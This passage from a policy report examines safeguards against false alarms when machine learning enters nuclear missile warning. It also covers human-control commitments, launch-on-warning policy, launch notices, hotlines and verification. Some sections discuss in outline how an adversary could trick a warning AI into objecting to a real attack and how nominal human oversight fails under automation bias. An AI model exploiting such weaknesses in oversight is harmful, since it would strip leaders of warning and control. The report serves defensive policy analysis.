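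That advantage depends on leaders already being able to launch on warning. A government whose warning system was too slow for this had to wait for an attack to land, so a false alarm could not lead it to launch. Faster software could let that government launch on warning for the first time.

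## Which changes to the warning system would catch a false alarm?

In 1979 and 1980, American officers recognised false attacks by comparing NORAD's displays with data directly from the sensors. Most proposals for using AI safely in missile warning aim to preserve such comparisons or extend them to machine-learning errors. There is little public evidence of how these proposals perform on warning equipment, so the case for them rests mainly on their logic, past alarms and research in other fields.

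| Change | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate result for each type of sensor | One strong reading that passes for two | Officers must reconcile disagreements |
| Access to raw data and a record of their origin | Errors between sensor and display; evidence counted twice | Time, specialists and larger data links |
| "Unknown" as a permitted answer | Confident answers about unfamiliar inputs | More tracks for people to judge |
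| AI that monitors the sensors | Faults and misleading viewing conditions | Doubt about some true warnings |
| Separate test and live data | Simulations that reach live displays | Duplicate equipment, less realistic exercises |
| Adversarial tests, and trials beside the old system | Weaknesses that ordinary tests miss | Years of running two systems |
| Training on machine errors | Crews that accept false output | Crews may also reject true output |
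| AI that looks for evidence against an alarm | Alarms that nobody has time to question | Could suppress a true warning |

### One result for each type of sensor

Software can assess infrared and radar data separately and display both results beside any combined score. Each result needs three possible values: the sensor detected missiles, it searched the right place and found none, or it could not have detected them yet. If the display shows only that there are no radar tracks, operators cannot tell which of the last two is true.

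A radar's failure to find missiles is evidence against an attack only if the radar could have seen them. Suppose a radar with a clear view detects real missiles 95 percent of the time and confirms a false report 1 percent of the time. If it searches and finds nothing, the odds of an attack fall to about a twentieth of what they were. If the missiles would still be below its horizon, finding nothing does not change the odds. Stanislav Petrov was in this position when he made his decision in 1983.

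In *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, space policy specialist Peter L. Hays (2026) says that fusion software must preserve corroboration from independent sensors, and warns that faster processing could bypass those sensors. Displaying each sensor's results separately causes no delay unless a government orders its officers to wait for radar.

### Raw data and their origin

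Each alert could record which satellite made the measurements, when it made them, and which software version processed them, and could link to the infrared images. Officers could then notice if two reports rely on the same measurement, or if a missile appears on the display but not in the image. The Defense Innovation Unit already requires a record of data sources in its planned intelligence tool.

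Such a record becomes more important as commands merge their data. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. Operators can assess threats faster with it, but having separate systems also gave them several places to check a warning.

Hays wants AI systems to explain their assessments in clear, sequential steps. This is harder for neural networks than for the transparent, predictable software that, according to Mishra and Reiner, nuclear planners have traditionally preferred. An explanation is also weaker evidence than the measurements, because software that gives a wrong answer may give a plausible reason for it.

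Access to raw infrared images is of little use unless a trained specialist is on shift to interpret them. The images also have to reach the specialist without passing through the main computers, so that a single fault or intruder cannot corrupt both the images and the warning report.

### When the answer should be "unknown"

A classifier normally has to assign one of the labels its designers gave it, even when none fits. *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (Falcone, 2019), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, cites an experiment in which image-recognition software labelled a pattern of static as a lion with 99.99 percent confidence.

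Calibration helps only with familiar inputs, so engineers can add a test that measures how closely an input resembles the training data, and have the software label it "unknown" when the resemblance is too weak. The display could also show the number of similar past cases, since a score of 98 percent based on 40,000 tracks is much stronger evidence than the same score based on 12.

Letting the software label a track "unknown" would give officers more work. If it did so for 2 percent of 1,000 tracks a day, they would have 20 more to examine, which they could probably manage in peacetime. But a large nuclear attack would also be unfamiliar to the software, and might produce hundreds of "unknown" labels within minutes. The software must therefore pass every "unknown" track to a person, and officers must not read the label as "probably false".

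The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reports a common concern that there have been too few nuclear crises to train AI effectively. Letting the software answer "unknown" shows officers when it is working without the data it needs, though it doesn't supply that data.

### Monitoring the sensors

AI can learn the normal pattern of a satellite's temperature, noise, pointing and clock, and flag departures from it. Agahi takes this idea from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, for the idea of comparing plumes with known missile signatures. Mishra and Reiner describe machine learning that detects anomalies and predicts equipment failures in nuclear command systems. The News (2026), reporting on SIPRI's latest yearbook, says experts believe AI in these systems is limited to support functions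 such as maintenance and monitoring. Sensor monitoring is therefore probably the proposal closest to current practice.

Hays puts this use of AI in the lowest of three risk categories. That is reasonable when a flag sends an engineer to check a detector, but less so when it affects how officers judge an apparent attack. Hays puts command-centre software that prioritises information in the middle category, because it can bias decisions by changing what leaders see.

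In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the satellite was probably working but registered sunlight as a missile launch, so fault monitoring alone would probably not have caught the error. The monitor also has to check viewing conditions, such as the angle between the Sun, the satellite and the ground. Software can calculate this angle from the satellite's orbit without machine learning.

How useful such a flag is depends on when the enemy attacks. Suppose half of all false alarms occur in a Sun geometry that exists 2 percent of the time. If attacks come at random times, the flag multiplies the odds that an alarm is false by 25. But an enemy can calculate the same geometry and wait for it. If every attack came at such a time, the flag would instead double the odds that the alarm is a real attack.

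### Keeping tests out of the live system

The simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's displays in 1979 shows why test data should be kept separate from live data. Machine learning makes this separation more important, because engineers replay old launches, run simulated attacks and retrain models on the results. They can copy live data to the test system through hardware that can only send data one way. They can also sign test messages with a different cryptographic key, so that live computers reject them.

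Separating tests from real warnings costs money and makes it harder to run realistic exercises on the displays that crews use. It must also prevent the opposite mistake, in which officers ignore a real warning because it is labeled as a test, so the label needs as much protection as the warning.

### Attacking the software, then running it beside the old system

Hays recommends red teams, groups of specialists who play the attacker, and continuous checks after the software enters service. SIPRI calls for reliability testing backed by safety standards. A red team testing a warning model would search simulated glints, clock errors and missing data for combinations that produce a confident but false report of an attack. A team that finds none may have missed some for lack of time or imagination.

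Outsiders would find it hard to judge the results. Hays notes that the rules for certifying nuclear command systems are classified, and he says proprietary software and excessive secrecy between programmes hinder independent audits.

In a staged trial, the old and new systems receive the same live data, but officers see only the old system's reports. Engineers then study every disagreement. Suppose that out of 1,000 real launches, the old system misses ten and the new one misses five others. Replacing the old system would halve the number of missed launches, but the five still missed would be ones the old system had detected. Passing on every warning from either system would catch all 1,000 launches, but officers would also receive both systems' false alarms.

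At the 2014 rate, detecting 1,000 launches would take about three years, and they still wouldn't include a large attack. The old software may also be unable to process data from new satellites, which would rule out a direct comparison.

Researchers have tried a cheaper test, running people through crisis scenarios. In April 2025, more than 60 officials, technical experts and others in Washington used the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), a scenario exercise. SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm with three scenarios and participants from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. These exercises can show how people might use AI in a crisis, but they don't test whether a particular warning model works.

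### Training crews on machine errors

Falcone argues that crews examine tracks less carefully when a system keeps producing false ones, so a filter that removes false tracks should make them more vigilant. This is plausible, but so is the opposite effect, suggested by Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate automation: crews may stop checking tracks when almost all of them are right.

Simulators can expose crews to errors that a good system rarely makes in service. Falcone wants leaders to train crews as critical users of data, and Hays rates AI-based training simulators as low risk. But crews who see these errors may come to trust the system too little. Falcone cites experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it and became more likely to choose a less accurate human forecaster.

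A course made up mostly of false alarms might teach officers to dismiss real ones. Instructors could mix convincing false warnings with real ones that look doubtful, and mark crews down for trusting a false warning as well as for dismissing a real one.

### Should AI be allowed only to challenge a warning?

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes training an algorithm on past false alarms so that it could generate arguments that no launch is taking place, even when everyone fears an attack. Sankaran thinks AI might do little to speed up a warning system that is already fast, and would do more good by helping leaders who fear starting a war by mistake.

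A stricter rule would let AI challenge an attack warning but never raise one. The AI could not then create a false alarm, because officers and conventional programs would still have to detect any missiles. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that opaque recommendations can bias decision-makers towards acting, and the rule might also offset that bias.

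Sankaran's historical evidence is mixed. Petrov rejected a false alarm, but Sankaran's other example, the American general Leonard Perroots, was responding to real Soviet activity. During a NATO exercise in 1983, parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, and Perroots advised against raising readiness. An algorithm built to detect false alarms would have found none. An official American review called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

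There are also few false alarms to train a model on. The best-known ones had different causes, including the Moon, a faulty chip, test data and probably sunlight, so a model trained on them might not recognise the next one. A program that checks alerts against a list of known causes is more realistic. Part of this already exists. Saltini and colleagues say that analytical tools compare missile tracks with intelligence databases to assess whether an alert is genuine.

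The rule also cannot fully stop AI from strengthening a warning, because officers will draw conclusions when the AI does not flag the warning as doubtful. If the AI flags 90 percent of false alarms and, by mistake, 5 percent of real attacks, it leaves 10 percent of false alarms and 95 percent of real attacks unflagged, so a warning is more likely to be real if the AI has checked it and not flagged it.

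| Chance of attack before the AI's check | If the AI objects | If it does not object |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (calm period) | 0.06% | 9% |
| 50% (crisis) | 5% | 90% |

The leader imagined earlier, who would launch only if at least 75 percent sure of an attack, would wait after the original crisis warning but launch once the AI had failed to object. Yet one in ten warnings to which the AI did not object would be false.

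If the AI wrongly objects to the alarm in one real attack in 20, and its objection cancels the alarm, leaders lose the early warning of that attack. An enemy might try to make this happen more often. If it found a way to make the AI object to the alarm in 60 percent of real attacks, the chance of a real attack after an objection during a crisis would be 40 percent, but officers would still believe it was 5 percent.

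An enemy could hardly test such a trick on a secret system, and it would still face retaliation from submarines. It would be more tempted to try the trick against a country that relies on missiles in silos, because that country might lose them if it missed the warning.

These problems are less serious if the AI can add an objection but not remove, downgrade or delay the warning. The objection should include a cause that officers can check, such as sunlight on cloud, and what another sensor should detect if that cause is right. Engineers should build the AI with different data from the detection software, or the two may make the same mistakes. A complete ban on AI that raises warnings may come too late for the United States if FORGE uses machine learning as widely as its maker claims.

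### An invented alarm, minute by minute

The following scenario is invented. During a crisis, a machine-learning model that processes satellite data reports five ICBMs with 98 percent confidence. Minute 0 is when the missiles would have left their silos. The country under apparent attack has a second satellite that views the same area from another angle.

| Minute | What the safeguards show | What the crew can conclude |
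|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared: five missiles. Radar: no view until about minute 10. The origin record shows live data, but one satellite and one model produced all five tracks. | A single error could explain all five tracks. The lack of radar tracks means nothing yet. |
| 2 | Sensor monitoring finds no fault but flags unusual Sun geometry. The archive holds only 12 similar cases, so "unknown" replaces the 98 percent. | The original score does not apply. The crew opens a conference call anyway. |
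| 3 | The challenging AI suggests sunlight on high cloud and predicts that the second satellite will detect nothing. The raw images show bright points along cloud edges. | There is a specific explanation to test. |
| 4 | The second satellite has a clear view and detects no plumes. | An attack is now unlikely, but still possible. |
| 5 | The infrared results conflict, and radar still has no view. | Officers report an unconfirmed warning, probably sunlight, and stay on the call. |
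| 7 | Three of the points are still bright. | An ICBM's engines would have stopped by now. |
| 10–12 | Radar searches the predicted positions and finds nothing. | The lack of radar tracks now counts, and officers cancel the warning. |

The most useful new evidence arrives at minute 4, from the second satellite. If officers thought an attack was 50 percent likely, and the satellite would miss 5 percent of real launches, a report that it had detected nothing would lower their estimate to about 5 percent. Without the safeguards, the crew would have had a score of 98 percent and an empty radar screen, and might have misread both.

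Now suppose the attack is real and the enemy has timed it for the same Sun geometry. The first three minutes could look almost identical. But at minute 4 the second satellite detects the plumes, and radar confirms the missiles from about minute 10. The Sun flag and the AI's objection only added information and did not stop the conference, so leaders have lost no time.

If the flag had cancelled the alarm at minute 2 without a second satellite in place, only radar would have restarted the process, leaving leaders only about ten minutes. A missile with a ten-minute flight time would leave no time for the final radar check in either case.

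### Why a human in the loop is not enough

STRATCOM's commander promised in 2025 to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That promise should cover missile warning. But SIPRI points out that governments have not defined which actions need human control, and that some may mean a person must approve each step while others mean a person must supervise. Another SIPRI paper suggests that future talks examine exactly how much control is required. Hays argues that nominal oversight often fails under time pressure, complexity and automation bias.

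A person needs time to evaluate a machine's assessment rather than simply approve it. India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan during their conflict in May 2025, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one carried a nuclear warhead. The adviser may have had reasons to exaggerate the danger, but if the figure is right, the crew in the scenario would have had barely enough time to read the first report.

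Officers also need information that doesn't come from the software they are checking. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin's complaint that the system leaves a decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". SIPRI fears that operators may gradually mistake a machine's suggestions for their own judgement. To prevent this, an officer could look at the images and record an opinion before seeing the model's score, as participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment did before receiving advice, though this would use up some of the available seconds. Hays suggests showing leaders the trade-offs between several courses of action instead of a yes-or-no choice.

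An officer who has time and good evidence that a warning is false still needs permission to act on that evidence. On 3 June 1980, the Strategic Air Command duty controller's instructions required him to alert the bomber crews, although NORAD had no sign of a launch. Rules could let officers mark a warning as doubtful and protect them from punishment for honest mistakes.

This authority should not let an officer cancel a warning alone, since a mistaken officer could then suppress a real warning. The officer should instead pass the warning up the chain of command along with any doubts about it. Something close to this probably happened in 1983, if Podvig is right about how the alarm reached the General Staff.

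## What can governments change or agree on?

Better sensors, software and procedures make a false alarm less likely to reach a national leader. Governments can also change what happens if one does. A state can decide on its own not to launch missiles in response to a warning, but launch notices and hotlines require cooperation with another state.

### Ending launch on warning

A leader who waits until the predicted time of impact will recognize a false alarm because no missile will land. Waiting therefore removes the most direct way for a false alarm to cause nuclear war. In the earlier calculation for a 30-day crisis, there was a 49 percent chance that at least one alarm would outlast a 12-minute decision time. If leaders instead waited out the 30-minute flight of an ICBM, the chance of an alarm outlasting the wait would fall to about 0.4 percent. If they also required confirmation of nuclear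 explosions before launching, an unresolved alarm could lead to a launch only if the explosion sensors also failed.

A president could do this by ordering STRATCOM to remove launch under attack from its plans and stop training for it. The missiles would stay as they are, so a later president could reverse the order just as easily. De-alerting goes further and makes a fast launch physically impossible. Storing warheads away from their missiles, for instance, means that preparing to launch takes hours or days. Governments can also make it possible for leaders to wait by protecting submarines, command posts and communications well enough that retaliation doesn't depend on launching within the first half hour. A leader could then order retaliation while the incoming missiles were in flight, and crews would carry out the order only after sensors had confirmed explosions.

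Governments have lowered readiness before without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with ICBMs that were due for retirement, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. Bush's order ended the standing bomber alert, under which crews had gone to their planes during the false alerts of June 1980, but most silo missiles stayed ready to launch.

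The main objection to waiting is that missiles in silos may be destroyed before they can be launched. This risk matters less for the United States than for Russia or China, because by independent estimates US submarines carry more than twice as many deployed warheads as US silo missiles do. The United States could also retire its silo missiles, but Congress has made that harder. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence act signed in December 2025 made permanent a requirement for at least 400 deployed ICBMs, which Congress had previously renewed every year. The act also barred the Air Force from keeping fewer than 450 launch facilities. These rules only set minimum numbers, so a president could follow them and still decide to wait.

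Supporters of silo missiles often argue that an enemy would have to use up hundreds of warheads to destroy them. At two warheads per silo, destroying 450 silos would take 900 warheads. That benefit doesn't depend on launching the missiles early.

Russia and China would give up more by waiting, since both rely more heavily on land-based missiles. China seems to be moving away from waiting. Richter and Tom cite a 2020 Chinese military textbook that calls for keeping land-based missiles on high alert. They expect China to prefer technical remedies for false alarms to political or regulatory ones that would slow its reaction.

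Supporters of launch on warning also say it strengthens deterrence, because an enemy gains less from attacking silos that may be empty when the warheads arrive. A public promise to wait might weaken this effect, but probably not by much, because the missiles could still launch and no enemy could be certain that a president would keep the promise. Russian or Chinese officers who fear an American first strike could not be certain either, so the promise would do little to reassure them.

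De-alerting would reassure them more, because inspectors or satellites might be able to observe it, but it could cause a race in a crisis. If one side began putting warheads back on its missiles, the other might hurry to finish first. A race lasting hours would still give leaders more time than a ten-minute decision, and finishing first gains little against an opponent with submarines at sea. The race would be more dangerous between two states that depend on silos.

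For the United States, an order to wait looks like the better choice. It removes nothing from the forces, so it can't start a race to put anything back, and the 2022 posture review already states that American retaliation doesn't depend on launching under attack. Even with the order, a false alarm could still put forces on alert, and the other side might react.

### What the promises of human control cover

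Several governments have instead promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In the best-known promise, made on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In their interview with War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp called it a valuable first step and described progress since 2024 as modest. The promise is a political statement that doesn't define control or provide a way to check compliance. It would hold even if software alone judged that an attack was under way, as long as a person decided how to respond.

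The American, British and French promises are wider. The 2022 US posture review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. Britain and France describe their own long-standing policy in nearly the same words. Like STRATCOM's similar promise in 2025, these commitments should cover missile warning, but they do not specify how closely a person must check the software.

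American law is narrower than this policy. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, such as the validation of orders and the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to execute a president's decision. These safeguards apply mainly after the president has decided, whereas missile warnings come before the decision.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence into command, control* (2025), or resolution 80/23. It covers more than the launch decision, because it demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, which in American usage include early warning. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. However, it seems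 to allow software to assess an attack under human oversight.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions don't bind governments, even when they contain the word "demands". *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that all the nuclear-weapon states voted against it or abstained. The resolution acknowledges earlier affirmations by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia.

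The United States and Russia both voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes an American complaint about "creating a global governance regime" for AI, but that complaint concerned a companion resolution on military AI in general. The companion passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. China, Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained, so their reluctance over the nuclear resolution seems to be about nuclear command in particular. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious step towards lower risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

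### The American defence bill for 2027

Congress may soon write part of the American promise into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The draft ban would not cover the use of software to judge whether an attack is under way or to choose targets for a response.

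The draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Its stated policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would go further, banning AI from nuclear targeting and classing any use of AI relating to nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence", which should include missile warning. The committee left out the targeting ban.

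The draft may not become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. A procedural vote failed in the Senate that month, and the Senate had not taken up the committee's bill since. Staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise in November. If Congress doesn't pass one by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Congress starts again under Democratic majorities. Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the nuclear ban could well return.

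| Commitment | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision | Executive policy |
| British and French policy | Much the same, for their own national decisions | National policy |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Execution of the president's decision | Statement of policy in law |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
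| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications as a whole | Recommendation |
| US Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | The decision to launch or detonate | Binding on the Pentagon if enacted |

### Announcing launches in advance

When a detected rocket is real, a launch notice helps officers identify it, which a second sensor often can't do. In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any ICBM or SLBM. Dedicated offices in the two capitals exchange the notices, which give the planned date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices.

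The table sets this and similar agreements against past alarms.

| Agreement | Main provision | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of unidentified objects or interference detected by warning systems, if they could lead to nuclear war | Given Washington grounds to contact Moscow about the satellite blinded in 1975 |
| US–Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | Notice of all ICBM and SLBM launches | Identified the Soviet submarine missiles that alarmed NORAD in March 1980 |
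| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Voluntary notice of ballistic missile and space launches, by more than 140 states | Little in 1995, because Norway had already given notice |
| China–Russia agreement, 2009 | Notice of certain ballistic missile and space launches | Nothing in January 1978, because the Chinese missiles were simulated |

None of these would have helped much in September 1983, when the satellite falsely detected missile launches, or during NORAD's computer alerts in 1979 and 1980.

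Launch notices also have to reach the right officers in a form they can use. In 1995 Norway's announcement apparently never reached the Russian radar crew, and another treaty wouldn't have fixed that. STRATCOM's instruction shows one way to prepare crews. It sorts domestic and cooperative launches into types, one of which covers research rockets that American sensors might detect unexpectedly. An officer who has the day's list of such launches can compare a new track with it at once.

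An attacker could send a false launch notice as cover, so officers should use a notice to explain a missile only if the missile matches the announced time, place and direction. If Russia announced one test in the Pacific and radar detected five missiles heading for Montana, officers should not attribute those missiles to the test.

China has signed neither the 1988 agreement nor the Hague code, and it has no comparable one with the United States. But it warned Washington before testing an ICBM over the Pacific in September 2024, and the Pentagon welcomed this. A regular arrangement for such warnings would modestly extend what China already does with Russia.

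These agreements mostly leave out cruise missiles. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce their ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos that India accidentally fired into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. India admitted the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese commentator who argued in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a nuclear or conventional warhead, and that this could push states to consider using nuclear weapons first. Advance notice would help with tests and accidents during tests, but no government will announce cruise missile attacks in a war.

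### The data centre that never opened

In June 2000 Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would together share launch information from their warning systems. The plan built on a successful trial around the turn of the millennium, when Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case computers that misread the year 2000 produced a false alarm. The two governments then argued over taxes and legal liability for the Moscow site. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev tried to revive the plan in 2009, but the centre never opened.

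Such a centre might have been most useful in January 1995. An American officer with satellite data could have told a Russian colleague within minutes that a single rocket had left a known research site in Norway.

Asking the other side would have helped less in 1983. If a Soviet officer had asked whether the United States had launched five missiles, his American counterpart would have said no, but an attacker would have said the same. Suppose an innocent government always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it 98 percent of the time. If the officer initially thought an attack was 50 percent likely, a denial would lower his estimate only to 49.5 percent.

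Shared data are more persuasive if the receiving side can check them. An American officer could cite a cloud and a Sun angle that Soviet specialists could look up. Regular exchanges would also show over months whether the American reports matched what Soviet sensors had detected, although a government planning an attack could send accurate data until the day it attacked. The centre would therefore work best for explaining launches by third countries, about which neither side has much reason to lie.

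Both sides would lose some secrecy by sharing satellite warning data, because reports of what a satellite detected also reveal something about what it misses. Sharing processed reports rather than raw images limits this loss.

### Hotlines and AI incidents

Hotlines let leaders explain actions that the other side can see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It carried written text, which is easier to translate accurately than speech. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship, the Liberty, to investigate. Without that message, Soviet officers might have mistaken the flight for an intervention in the war.

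An early hotline message explaining the false alarm could have been valuable on 3 June 1980, when Strategic Air Command's crews started their engines. Moscow might not have believed it, but it would have given Soviet officers a reason to wait and watch. Writing, translating and delivering a message takes minutes, so a hotline is better suited to limiting the reaction to a false alarm than to deciding whether an incoming missile is real.

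Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. If a government treats contact as a favour it can withhold, the channel may be closed when it is most needed.

In September 2026 Washington announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Its value for missile warning will depend on what the two governments agree to report. If a machine-learning model mistakes sunlight for missiles and officers correct it within two minutes, neither military will want to reveal the flaw. They are more likely to use the channel when an error has visible effects, such as forces going on alert. Agreeing on the wording of a message in advance would save time. It could say, for example, that a technical fault caused the alert, that no attack is under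 way and that forces are returning to normal. The 1971 accidents agreement already covers some such events between Washington and Moscow, and a similar agreement with China could name software faults.

### Sharing the rulebook

Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states reveal their warning procedures to one another. He points out that many of the terms in STRATCOM's instruction are unique to STRATCOM, so American officers lack a common vocabulary for warning with their counterparts abroad, in many respects even with allies. For example, a Russian officer who heard that an "event conference" had met would need to know whether this was routine or one step from calling the president.

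Hayes's argument also rests on the number of states involved. During the Cold War, American warning mainly had to cover two nuclear-armed adversaries. Now it also has to cover North Korea and conflicts among other nuclear powers that could draw in the United States. Hayes thinks each state adjusts its command system to its opponents' behaviour, so American safety depends partly on how opponents interpret American actions.

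Hayes says the laws of armed conflict require states to do everything possible to avoid nuclear war, and calls such sharing a minimum starting point for meeting that duty. That legal claim is open to dispute, since those laws mainly govern how states fight, but the practical case for sharing doesn't depend on it. STRATCOM's release of its redacted instruction suggests that a government can describe the stages of warning without giving away everything that would help an attacker.

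Disclosing detailed procedures could still help an enemy. If it knew that officers had to wait for a certain sensor, it could try to disable that sensor first. States could start with less sensitive matters, such as definitions, the levels of conference and how each level affects the readiness of forces. China would have the most to explain, because outsiders don't know whether it requires confirmation by two kinds of sensor.

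### What could outsiders check?

Nuclear-armed states have already made promises about software that nobody could verify. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their missiles at each other's countries. Crews could do this by changing the target data in the missiles' computers, and could restore the old targets within minutes. Neither government could check what the other's computers contained.

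AI in a warning system is even harder to inspect. Inspectors can count silos from satellite images, but a computer running a simple filter looks the same as one running a neural network. Access to the code would reveal what the system can detect and how to deceive it. A government could instead give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of its software, a short value calculated from the code that changes if the code does. This would later show whether a particular program had changed, but not what the program does or whether the live system uses it.

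Governments could also exchange the results of agreed tests, such as how their software responds to simulated sunlight reflecting off clouds. Each would worry about exposing a weakness, and each could run the test on a version of the software built only for that purpose. Even if the results proved nothing about compliance, engineers might learn from them about causes of false alarms they hadn't considered.

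A promise about what forces do is easier to check than a promise about how software reaches its conclusions. If a state promised not to raise its forces' readiness on an unconfirmed warning, others might notice bombers moving or mobile missiles leaving their bases, but they would still have to find out what had prompted the movement.

Verification matters less when a state has no reason to cheat. A country that secretly weakens its checks on false alarms mainly endangers itself, whereas secretly building extra missiles may give it an advantage over its rivals. The exception is that a government that fears losing its silos may drop a check because it is slow, and hope that its software is good enough. The Pentagon's general attitude to AI is not reassuring. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January memo in which Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, says that moving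 too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

Inspectors with security clearances can examine systems that are closed to foreigners. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's testing office check that AI and autonomous systems work as expected against adaptive adversaries, and would create a record of failures and near misses. But the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

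The defence act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer users. A model that only a few warning crews use could fall below the threshold, so Congress would have to name missile warning in the law to guarantee an assessment.
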